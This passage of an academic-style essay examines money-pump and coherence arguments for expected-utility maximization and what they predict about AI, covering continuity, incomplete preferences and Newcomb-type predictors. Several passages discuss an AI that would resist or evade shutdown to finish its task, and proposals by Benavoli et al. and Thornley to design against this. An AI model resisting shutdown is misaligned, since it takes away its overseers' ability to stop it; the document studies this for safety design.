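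These objections have some force against an agent that supposedly cares only about money, but we can learn very little from them about what a training process might produce. Developers could reward a system for doing what it said it would do, and they would have good reason to, since people find it easier to work with a system whose plans they can rely on. A system trained this way might refuse the swap whether or not a philosopher could justify its attachment to the plan. Its preferences might even fit a utility function that takes broken plans into account, in which case it wouldn't really violate independence.

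Under a weaker form of resolute choice, an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers not to. This form doesn't help here because this agent prefers the million, but it is more useful to agents that cannot rank their options.

Only the second of these methods changes the preferences that led to the loss, and even that can leave the violation of independence in place. If an AI did pay the broker, its developers could stop the payments in several ways, most of them easier than making it maximize expected utility in every situation. We therefore cannot infer that an AI satisfies independence because it avoids such fees. An AI that starts each step with no record of its earlier plans is more likely to pay than one that keeps its plan in memory, so the risk depends partly on how the system is built.

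The fee is also small next to what the agent loses by being cautious. Taking the sure million over the near-sure gamble, which has an expected payout of $1.39 million, gives up $390,000 on average. Swapping a 10/11 chance of $5 million for a sure million gives up about $3.5 million on average. If developers select systems by their average winnings over many trials, that selection will affect the agent's taste for certainty far more than an occasional $100 fee will. But it favors one particular attitude to risk, maximizing average money, and would act just as strongly on a cautious expected-utility maximizer that no broker could exploit.

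### A penny to remove any risk

An agent can also violate continuity by refusing to accept any risk of disaster for the sake of a gain. In Gustafsson's example, the agent prefers two candy bars to one, but would rather have one bar for certain than any gamble between two bars and sudden death, however small the risk of death.

The agent must then be willing to pay a fixed price to remove any such risk. It prefers two bars to one by some margin, so it would presumably still prefer two bars minus a penny to one bar. It also prefers one bar to any gamble between two bars and death. By transitivity, it prefers two bars minus a penny to every such gamble. So it will pay the same penny whether the risk of death is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or arbitrarily small.

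None of these payments is a sure loss, because the risk might have killed the agent if it hadn't paid the penny to remove it. If a million agents each pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, they spend $10,000 in total and save about one life, which most people would call a bargain. If the risk is one in a trillion, a trillion agents spend $10 billion to save about one life. That looks extravagant, but the agents still aren't paying for something they could have kept for free.

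An expected-utility maximizer would stop paying at some point. If it values its life at $10 million, it would pay a penny to eliminate a risk of death only if that risk were at least one in a billion. Both agents pay to eliminate larger risks, so an observer could tell them apart only by testing how they respond to extremely unlikely dangers. Even then, the observer could not rule out a maximizer that valued its life much more highly.

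Gustafsson introduces the Principle of Limit Unexploitability to criticize the agent anyway. Under this principle, it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for a result that is arbitrarily likely to be what one would have had without any deal, minus the payment. An exploiter can make the risk as small as he likes and still collect the same penny for removing it, even though removing it will almost certainly make no difference. The principle also covers the opposite kind of agent, which will pay a fixed price for any chance of some wonderful prize.

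Gustafsson admits that this principle may be less plausible than the one about sure losses, though he still finds it compelling. Someone might reply that death is infinitely worse than losing a candy bar. He answers that the agent should then be willing to pay any finite amount to reduce its risk of death by any amount, which seems fanatical. But he concedes that infinite differences in value may justify this, and that his argument works best against agents whose values don't include such differences.

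A rule called Stochastic Leximin shows that this is a real gap in the case for expected utility. An agent that follows the rule compares two gambles by their chances of the worst possible outcome and prefers the one with the smaller chance. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of the next-worst outcome, and so on. If the agent's ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive, its preferences over gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. But they violate continuity, because no improvement in the better outcomes can make up for even a tiny increase in the chance of the worst.

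Gustafsson credits Kacper Kowalczyk with the point that no money pump can inflict a sure loss on this agent. Because the agent satisfies independence, it doesn't change its mind about a plan when some of the uncertainty is resolved, so it doesn't need to pay to restrain its later choices. It would also never choose a plan whose results are worse in every case. So avoiding sure losses isn't enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximizer, even if the money pumps for the other three axioms all work.

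### Whether capable AI would accept small risks

Bales doubts that advanced AI would avoid this quasi-exploitation, in which an agent pays over and over for negligible reductions in risk. Suppose that developers design an AI to promote wellbeing, and that it counts suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might then regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and accept a fixed loss to remove any chance of it, however small. The AI would be applying a simple moral view to an extreme case, which doesn't show a lack of competence.

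A stranger might try to cheat such an AI by asking for £100 and promising to prevent infinite suffering in return. Even a tiny chance that the promise is true would seem to justify paying, but Bales replies that the AI should also consider what else it could do with the £100. The stranger is probably lying, so another use of the money is likely to offer a better chance of preventing the same suffering. An AI that compares its options properly will therefore often refuse. This reply depends on the AI being able to find a better use for the money. It is also less reassuring if the stranger can create the danger as well as offer to remove it, although the stranger is then making a threat, and threats also work on expected-utility maximizers.

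Bales suggests that one could predict AI behavior without assuming continuity, since there are mathematical models of agents that violate it. But these models rule out less behavior, so they may be of little use in predicting what an AI will do. Alternatively, one could keep continuity as a simplification that makes the model easier to use, without claiming that exploitation arguments support it.

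Some researchers want AI to violate continuity on purpose. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider an AI that gains more by finishing its task than by obeying an instruction to shut down. If it maximizes ordinary expected utility, a sufficiently valuable task will outweigh the instruction. They propose giving it utilities in layers, so that it first compares its options by whether they respect the human's instruction about shutdown, and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can then make up for evading a shutdown.

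Strict priority has the kind of drawback that Gustafsson describes. Almost anything a system does could slightly change the chance that it will fail to shut down when told to. If the AI acts on every such difference, it will give up a lot of useful work for tiny gains in obedience, and the layer concerned with its task may hardly ever affect its choices. To avoid this, the designers would have to make the AI treat sufficiently small differences as ties. They might well accept that complication, or some lost work, to get an AI that people can switch off. They would then be deliberately building an AI that does not maximize expected utility.

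## Choosing between options the agent cannot rank

Thornley describes an agent that can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If it were indifferent, it would prefer whichever option came with an extra dollar, just as someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills prefers whichever pot gains an eleventh. But adding a dollar to the egg or to the album still leaves this agent without a preference. It has a preferential gap, which means that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

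An agent that is indifferent between A and B has both A ≽ B and B ≽ A, while an agent with a gap between them has neither and so violates completeness. Having to take one of them when it faces the choice doesn't make its preferences complete. If an agent sometimes swaps the egg for the album and sometimes the album for the egg, its behavior fits indifference and a gap equally well. If it also sometimes keeps the album when it could have the egg and a dollar, it has a gap.

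An agent can satisfy completeness without having compared all its options in advance. *Money-Pump Arguments* likens preferences to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing every sum, so a finite machine could satisfy the axiom. Thornley hopes to keep AI from resisting shutdown by designing it to violate completeness. The AI would be unable to rank shutting down earlier against shutting down later, so it would not give up anything to influence the timing.

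### What depends on completeness

The von Neumann–Morgenstern proof requires a probability at which the agent is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble over the best and worst outcomes. An agent that cannot rank some options may have no such probability. Gustafsson cites an example from the economist Robert Aumann, in which someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, but prefers the gamble if coffee is unlikely. For a range of probabilities between these, they may be unable to rank the two.

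Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness. The dean's schemes do not, but they count only against cyclic preferences, and an agent can violate transitivity without having cyclic preferences. For example, a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three.

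An exploiter can turn these preferences into a cycle by adding small charges. The drinker prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for free, because of the taste. But they also prefer one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, and two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents, because each pair tastes the same and the first option is cheaper. The exploiter can now take money from them in the same way as from the dean's candidate.

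But if the drinker cannot rank the options they were previously indifferent between, a cent need not create a preference, and the cycle never forms. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson, 2016) accordingly finds that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences. Gustafsson's argument for independence relies on completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity relies on those two and independence. If no exploitation argument supports completeness, those for the other axioms apply only to agents that already have complete preferences.

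### Two trades that may cost a dollar

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest scheme against a preferential gap. The agent holds the egg and knows in advance which trades the exploiter will offer. The exploiter first offers the album for the egg. If the agent refuses, it keeps the egg and the exploiter makes no further offer. If it accepts, the exploiter offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar.

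The agent can't rank the egg against the album, so it might accept the first offer and trade the egg for the album. It also can't rank the album against the egg minus a dollar, so it might accept the second offer and trade back. It would then have its egg, but one dollar less than if it had refused both offers.

The agent could refuse at either step without going against any preference, so the scheme is not a forcing one like the dean's. Gustafsson adds that it is a poor way to make money, since an agent that accepts the first offer may refuse the second. The exploiter would then have swapped an album for an egg, which he may not have wanted to do.

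Being unable to rank options can still be expensive for an agent that picks at random. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it can't rank its options. An exploiter offers to swap the agent's object for another for free, then offers the first one back for a dollar. The agent loses the dollar one time in four, and the exploiter can start again with whichever object the agent now holds. A hundred rounds cost the agent about $25 on average, and it still can't rank the two objects. An AI that deals with each offer separately and keeps no record of earlier ones could be in this position. It would then lose money repeatedly, like the short-sighted candidate, even though its preferences never require it to pay.

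### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down prevents these losses. An agent that swaps the egg for the album has turned down the egg. The egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg, so the agent keeps the album. It could also have kept the egg from the start. It loses nothing either way, and it still has no preference between the egg and the album.

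He also proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers it will get, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. It will go on only if at least one of B and C is not worse than A. To force the agent against a preference at the second choice, the policy would have to rule out B for being worse than A and leave the agent with C, which it likes less than B. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent would not have gone on, because both later options would be worse than A. The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

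An agent that doesn't know what is coming can end up with no option its policy allows. Suppose it swaps the egg for the album, and someone then takes the album, so it must choose between the egg minus one dollar and the egg minus two. The policy forbids both because they are worse than the egg the agent gave up. But an agent indifferent between the egg and the album could have made the same swap and lost the album too, so complete preferences would not have prevented this loss.

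### An agent that pays out of caution

Gustafsson agrees that Chang's scheme doesn't force anyone to make the trades, but he uses it as the first step in an argument that preferential gaps are irrational. He considers it irrational to make both trades, because the agent knowingly pays for what it could have kept for free. He then applies his Principle of Rational Decomposition: if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational but its sequence of choices is not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. People make choices one at a time, so a rule that prohibited the whole sequence but allowed every step could not guide anybody.

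He argues that the mistake must be the first trade, because by the second the egg is gone and the agent is only picking between two things it can't rank. He also holds that whether a choice is rational may depend on what the agent expects, but not on what it will actually do later. So the first trade is irrational even if the agent then keeps the album.

This gives him a rule of precaution. An agent that can have X should not move on to a choice between X− and Y unless it prefers Y to X−. The rule protects the agent from Chang's scheme, because it tells the agent to keep the egg. But an exploiter can take advantage of the agent's caution. He announces four offers and will stop as soon as the agent accepts one:

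1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent reasons backward from the last offer.

- At the fourth offer it can't rank the egg against the album minus a dollar, so it might do either.
- At the third, accepting gets it the album. Refusing might get it the album minus a dollar and can't get it anything it prefers to the album. The rule of precaution tells it to accept.
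- At the second, the choice is therefore between the egg minus $2 and the album. It can't rank these, so it might do either.
- At the first, accepting gets it the egg minus $1. Refusing might get it the egg minus $2 and can't get it anything it prefers. So it pays.

A longer list with gradually falling payments could make the first payment much larger, as with the dean's million-dollar list.

The agent could have refused all four offers and kept the egg for free, and no refusal would have gone against its preferences. It pays only because it doesn't trust itself to refuse the other offers. An agent that was certain it would break such ties by keeping what it has would have no reason to pay. Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do, because it shows that the risky option is irrational in any case. This reply depends on his premises, and critics have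 challenged two of them.

Rabinowicz offered a counterexample to the claim that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational step. In it, an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. On the first, the album is best, then the egg, then the egg minus a dollar. On the second, the egg is best, then the egg minus a dollar, then the album. Trading the egg for the album is sensible on the first ranking, and trading the album for the egg minus a dollar is sensible on the second, but the two trades together leave the agent worse off on both. Gustafsson answers that the example assumes an agent that is short-sighted or mistaken about its later choice, and that if only the sequence is at fault, the agent still has no guidance at any moment. But an agent can get guidance from a record of its past choices, and Thornley's policy specifies what to refuse at the second trade.

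The other disputed premise is that only the options still open matter to a choice, which was also at issue with the broker's $100 fee. Rejecting this premise here requires only the weaker form of resolute choice, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach. An agent that follows it keeps to its plan unless it prefers not to. If the agent plans to keep the egg, it will refuse the fourth offer, because it doesn't prefer the album minus a dollar. Because it knows this, it can safely refuse the other three.

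Gustafsson grants that his argument fails if rationality requires the Conservative Approach, but he doubts that it does. He can't see what would be irrational about accepting the fourth offer when the agent doesn't like that option any less. He may be right about rationality, but a prediction about AI requires only that an AI could follow the approach and expect to keep following it. A program that stores its plan can do both. More recently, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

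### A contract between two pizza eaters

An agent could avoid every scheme described so far by refusing any trade between options it can't rank. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that refusing these trades has its own disadvantage. Wentworth had written four years earlier that such an agent isn't necessarily making a mistake, but a colleague then persuaded him otherwise.

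They imagine that they have to share a pizza and that either of them can veto a change of topping. Their utilities for three of the toppings are as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about how anchovy compares with either, which leaves gaps in the pair's preferences. If one treats those gaps as indifference, no utility function fits, because anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, while pepperoni would need a higher utility than mushroom.

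Suppose John and David start with mushroom half the time and someone offers them anchovy. The other half, they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they signed a contract giving up both vetoes, they would eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. John's average utility would rise from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

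The contract doesn't always benefit both John and David. If they start with mushroom only a quarter of the time, giving up both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would lose anchovy so often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery in which John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of one third. The pair then gains and loses anchovy equally often, each a quarter of the time, so the only overall change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

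They apply the same reasoning to a single agent with gaps in its preferences. Whenever it prefers B to A but can't rank C against either, it can add a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. With the right probabilities, it gets C as often as before and sometimes gets B where it would have gotten A. If no three options are related this way, a utility function already describes the agent's choices. They conclude that agents with gaps have a reason to commit to more complete preferences, or to change themselves to have them.

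Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract, but when they trade they consider only the pizza in front of them. A better trader might accept mushroom in the hope of swapping it with a vegetarian for sausage, which John and David both like best. They also need to agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find probabilities that suit them both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the first problem matters less if a designer or a training process sets the preferences beforehand and the system only acts on them. That seems the most plausible way for the argument to apply to AI, because it doesn't require the AI to want to change itself.

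### Comparing gambles with a gap in them

Another difficulty is that the contract replaces mushroom with anchovy and anchovy with pepperoni, and the pair does not jointly prefer the new pizza in either case. The contract looks better only if one compares the overall chances of getting each pizza and ignores which pizza replaces which.

Philosophers discuss this problem using two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives the agent the egg on heads and the album on tails. The second gives it the album and a dollar on heads, and the egg and a dollar on tails. The second gamble offers the same chance of each object, plus a dollar, so a principle called Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer it. But however the coin lands, the agent will not prefer the second gamble's prize to the first's. A rival principle, Statewise Maximality, therefore allows it to have no preference between the gambles.

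Francis and Gustafsson side with Stochastic Dominance. Suppose that someone can't rank an apple against an orange, and that both are better than poison in every respect. If a fair coin decides whether they get an apple or poison, it surely doesn't matter which one goes with heads, and the same holds for an orange or poison. From this they show that it also doesn't matter which one goes with heads when the coin decides between the apple and the orange. Consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

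| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble is the previous one with poison and a piece of fruit swapped, so the agent should be indifferent between the two. By transitivity, it should be indifferent between the first gamble and the last. Those two give the same result in state 3, but the apple and the orange are swapped in the other two states. So the agent should not care which of those states gives which fruit, and if we add a dollar to both fruits in one gamble, it should prefer that gamble.

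This supports a step that Wentworth and Lorell's argument needs. But the proof assumes transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, which requires agents to ignore states where two gambles give the same result and is closely related to independence. A coherence argument would be circular if it used those axioms to show that an agent should fill its preference gaps, then used the absence of gaps to defend the axioms.

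Gaps also give a reason to doubt independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that independence conflicts with Negative Dominance if an agent has gaps across a rich enough range of outcomes. Negative Dominance is the principle that one should prefer one gamble to another only if some result of the first is better than some result of the second. The paper takes this conflict as a reason to explore theories that give up independence.

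Francis and Gustafsson would rather give up Negative Dominance. They compare a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation with a coin toss between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, less than the certain job on both, so someone who values salary and vacation in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the certain job. Yet that person might be unable to rank it against either of the other two jobs. The example is persuasive for someone with those tastes, but it doesn't show that an agent with other tastes would lose anything by following Negative Dominance.

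### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's policy only rules out options, and his proof assumes that the agent knows what offers it will get. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a more general rule in reply to Wentworth and Lorell. He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if non-forcing ones don't work either. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

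His theorems require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. They do not require transitivity. The agent's preferences about the egg and the album meet this condition, since it only prefers having either object with an extra dollar to having the same object without it.

The rule builds on one called Strong Maximality. The agent first eliminates every option that it likes less than another. It then eliminates any remaining option if it is indifferent between that option and an eliminated one. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks any that was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In Chang's scheme, an agent that now holds the album finds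 both keeping it and buying back the egg acceptable. But buying back the egg was worse than keeping the egg from the start, so the agent keeps the album.

Petersen proves results for agents with different amounts of foresight.

- An agent that considers one choice at a time and follows Strong Maximality is unexploitable when the outcomes are certain. It may still lose a dollar to Chang's scheme, because that scheme isn't forcing.
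- An agent that looks ahead, picks a plan and keeps re-evaluating it is also opportunistic if it follows Dynamic Strong Maximality. Any plan that it finds acceptable at the start remains acceptable later, and it never comes to accept a plan that it would have rejected at the start. This also holds under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
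- An agent that uses backward induction needs a way to deal with ties. Petersen borrows one from Rabinowicz, in which the agent works out a separate solution for each way of breaking a tie and then picks the solution it likes best. With plain Strong Maximality this doesn't guarantee opportunism, but with the dynamic rule it does, even without the proviso about probabilities.

These theorems answer the claim that incomplete preferences lead to needless losses. The pizza eaters lose out because they veto every trade they can't rank. If an agent compared whole plans and preferred the overall result, it could agree from the start to trade mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, without a contract. But it would make the same trades as an agent that had signed one.

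### Whether the gaps survive

This raises the worry, which Petersen calls trammelling, that an agent following such a rule will, over many choices, come to behave as if its preferences were complete. For example, after swapping the egg for the album, the agent refuses to buy the egg back for a dollar, just as it would if it preferred the album.

Repeated choices between the same goods make the worry more serious. Suppose an agent can't rank an apple against an orange. On Monday it chooses an orange over an apple and a dollar, and on Tuesday it chooses an apple over an orange. Neither choice goes against a preference, but the agent ends up with an apple and an orange when it could have had both and a dollar. To avoid such losses, an agent that has turned down an apple and a dollar for an orange must not later give up an orange for an apple and less than a dollar. After enough choices of this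 kind, an observer could infer the agent's price for oranges relative to apples and predict its next choice almost as well as if it had a complete ranking.

Petersen argues that this isn't a change in the agent's preferences. If the agent knows what choices it may face, it chooses a plan for all of them at the start. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

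Cases in which the agent doesn't foresee a later choice are harder for Petersen. If the agent trades the egg for the album and is then unexpectedly offered the egg minus a dollar, the extended rule requires it to keep the album, even though it can't rank the album against the new offer, so some trammelling occurs. Petersen proves that none occurs if the surprise only rearranges options the agent already knew about. If new options appear, he divides all the options into classes, such that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent's choice then always remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes.

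This bound is less reassuring for the egg and the album. It assumes that if the agent can rank A against B and B against C, it can also rank A against C. But the agent can rank the egg with a million dollars against the egg alone, and presumably against the album, even though it can't rank the egg alone against the album. So options don't fall into separate classes if a large enough sum would make them comparable. The theorem fits agents for which no improvement to one kind of option makes it comparable with another kind, which is closer to what Thornley wants for shutdown.

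Wentworth objected in a comment on Petersen's post that the argument about plans merely moves the trammelling to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favored that plan, and its behavior is what matters for shutdown. Petersen replied that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent offered the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album might pick the album today, but pick the egg with a dollar if it faced the same options afresh. He added that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions on how the agent acts.

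Both seem right about different predictions. An observer may never notice the gaps in an AI's preferences while watching it carry out one long plan. But if many copies of the AI start in the same situation, some may take the album and others the egg with a dollar. A strict preference for either option wouldn't explain that split. Indifference wouldn't explain it either if some copies in another trial choose the plain egg over the album.

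Critics of incomplete preferences can also argue that they are unnecessary. Any preferences that meet Petersen's condition have at least one complete and transitive extension, which keeps all the original preferences and ranks the options they left unranked. Designers could therefore always build an AI with complete preferences that never makes a choice that is a mistake by the original preferences. In the egg example, adding a rule that the album is worth $500 more than the egg would be enough.

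Such an AI is possible, but that doesn't mean developers or training will produce it. If Petersen's agent avoids the same needless losses, then penalizing those losses gives no reason to replace it. A complete ranking does have one practical advantage in that it needs no memory. An AI that values the album at $500 more than the egg will never give up the album for the egg minus a dollar, even if it has forgotten how it got the album. An AI with a gap in its ranking has to remember its plan or what it turned down, and if it forgets, the exploiter can start collecting dollars again.

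## A seller who predicts what the buyer will choose

An agent can satisfy all four axioms and hold consistent beliefs, and still lose money to someone who predicts its choices. Philosophers have argued about such predictors since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the player to take both.

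Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* considers a version where the player is 99% confident that the prediction was right. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by the payoff a player should expect on learning that they have chosen them. A player who learns they took only the opaque box should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A player who learns they took both should expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So EDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

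Causal decision theory (CDT) weighs options by what they would cause, and the player's choice cannot change what the predictor did yesterday. If the player assigns probability q to the million being there, the opaque box alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more. So CDT recommends taking both.

Under both CDT and EDT, an agent maximizes expected utility, but the two theories use different probabilities. CDT uses Cr(s), the agent's probability for each state of the world, where the act cannot influence the states. EDT uses Cr(s | a), the agent's probability for that state given the act. The two probabilities are the same in most decisions, because most acts are not evidence about things they cannot affect.

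Players who take both boxes usually leave with far less money than players who take only one, but nobody has exploited them. They came with nothing and leave with $1,000, which is usually all the money in the boxes when they choose.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale, called the Adversarial Offer, in which followers of CDT do pay. A buyer who cares only about money may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer knows this, and both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

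| The seller predicted that the buyer would take | Box 1 contains | Box 2 contains |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| Box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| Neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing $3. The seller therefore gains $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average, and the buyer loses the same amount. A buyer who follows EDT expects this loss and declines.

A buyer who follows CDT starts from his beliefs about yesterday's prediction. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. He expects box 1 to contain $3 × (p₀ + p₂) and box 2 to contain $3 × (p₀ + p₁). These add up to $3 × (1 + p₀), which is at least $3, so he expects at least one box to contain $1.50 or more. Buying that box for $1 therefore gives him an expected profit of at least $0.50. He buys it, and then agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

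The seller can make money even if she is right less than 75% of the time. If she knows that the buyer will take one of the boxes, she only needs to predict which one with better than the 50% accuracy of a coin toss. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05, while the seller makes $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.055, per sale on average.

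People are often this predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting its opponent's next move. By October 2020, it had played about 2.2 million rounds and had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost.

### Twenty cents to avoid Tuesday

The Adversarial Offer produces a loss only on average, and CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate that average. So Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20.

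A buyer who follows CDT knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if the seller offers them. On Monday, he forecasts that purchase as an outsider would. He expects to pick an empty box 75% of the time and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays $0.20 to avoid the purchase. He could have kept all his money by refusing to pay on both days.

Like the candidate who pays the dean up front, the buyer pays to stop himself from making a later choice. The candidate's preferences were cyclic, but the buyer's satisfy all four axioms. He values every dollar equally, and his probabilities obey the usual rules on both days. He pays because, under CDT, he treats Tuesday's purchase as evidence about the boxes while it is still in the future, but not when he comes to make it.

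This is a problem for the coherence argument, even if every agent that does not maximize expected utility incurs needless losses somewhere. Those losses give an AI a reason to become an expected-utility maximizer only if doing so prevents them, and here it does not. Hájek made the same point about Dutch books, which count against inconsistent beliefs only because consistent beliefs protect against them.

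Defenders of the coherence argument could reply that the buyer's preferences are fine but he is mistaken about what he is buying. The axioms govern how an agent ranks gambles, not which gamble it accepts when it buys a box. For example, CDT may treat box 1 as a 50% chance of $3 when EDT treats it as a 25% chance. The reply seems right, but it means that the axioms need a further rule about how an agent should form expectations about its own acts. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept Dutch book arguments for expected utility but ignore them when they count against CDT.

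### What the seller knows

Gustafsson does not count a loss to a better-informed exploiter as a sign of irrationality, and the seller seems to be better informed than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this objection in a footnote. If an outside predictor fills the boxes and hands them to the seller, who never looks inside, she knows no more about their contents than the buyer does but still makes the same profit.

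I think this reply works. Gustafsson excludes better-informed exploiters because ignorance can excuse a loss. Although the buyer doesn't know which box is full, he knows he will probably pick an empty one, which is reason enough to decline.

One of Arif Ahmed's cases has no predictor. As Kment presents it, an agent must choose whether to raise its arm, and each option is a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together made it inevitable that the arm would stay down. Raising the arm pays $10 if they did and costs $1 if they didn't. Keeping it down pays $1 if they did and costs $10 if they didn't. The agent is certain that the past and the laws determine everything it does.

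Raising the arm pays $9 more than keeping it down, whatever the past was like, so CDT recommends raising it. But if the agent raises its arm, then the past did not make it keep its arm down, so it loses $1. It would have gained $1 by keeping its arm down. The person on the other side of the bet can win without any special information, as long as the agent follows CDT and believes in determinism.

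Kment thinks that Ahmed is right about this case and that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem. He proposes that agents evaluate their options using EDT on the assumption that facts outside their influence determine what they do, and using CDT on the opposite assumption, then average the two results, weighted by how likely each assumption is. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against Adam Elga's related dilemma about determinism. She treats the laws of nature as predictors and relies on the fact that an agent's estimates can depend on its own decision.

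The AI safety researcher Abram Demski presented a more general scheme in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and later revised it. In the revised version, a bookmaker finds an act that CDT and EDT value differently, sells the agent a side bet on that act just before the decision, and buys it back for less during the decision.

Suppose the buyer in the Adversarial Offer thinks he is equally likely to take either box. The bookmaker sells him a ticket for $0.20. The ticket pays him $1.50 if he takes box 1 and it is empty, costs him $1.50 if he takes box 1 and it is full, and is void if he takes box 2. Beforehand, he thinks box 1 has a 75% chance of being empty if he takes it, so the ticket is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $1.50 − 0.25 × $1.50), or about $0.38, to him. While choosing, he follows CDT and treats box 1 as equally likely to be full or empty, so the ticket looks worthless and he sells it back for $0.10. He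 loses $0.10 whichever box he takes, so the bookmaker doesn't need to predict his choice.

The scheme fails if the buyer foresees that he will sell the ticket back, because he then has no reason to buy it. Demski's first version avoided this problem because the seller makes the second offer whether or not the agent accepted the first, much as Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter does. The same change works here. If the bookmaker will offer the buyer $0.10 to take the other side of the bet whether or not he bought the ticket, the buyer foresees that he will accept, so he buys the ticket to protect himself.

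Demski's argument also requires the agent to be unsure what it will do. If it is certain that it won't take box 1, a bet on what happens if it does is worth nothing to it. Demski concludes only that an agent's causal and evidential estimates should agree for any act it thinks it might perform, not that EDT is correct.

### Coins, stable choices and cautious beliefs

The Adversarial Offer assumes that the buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict. If he had one, such as a coin, he could use it to choose a box. A seller who expected him to buy one box would have put $3 in the other, so he would find the money half the time and gain $0.50 on average.

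But under CDT he never has a positive reason to toss the coin. If he thinks one box is more likely to be full, he should take that one. If he thinks they are equally likely, tossing a coin looks no better than taking box 1, and he might break the tie by taking whichever comes first in the alphabet. Ahmed makes a similar point with a case in which Death has predicted which of two cities a traveller will be in and is waiting there. For a small fee, the traveller can use a coin that Death cannot predict. The philosopher James Joyce replies that a traveller who already gives each city a 50% chance of being safe would be paying for a chance they think they already have.

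A seller can also punish randomizing by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. A buyer who follows CDT takes this loss into account because the toss causes it, and so goes back to picking the box that looks better.

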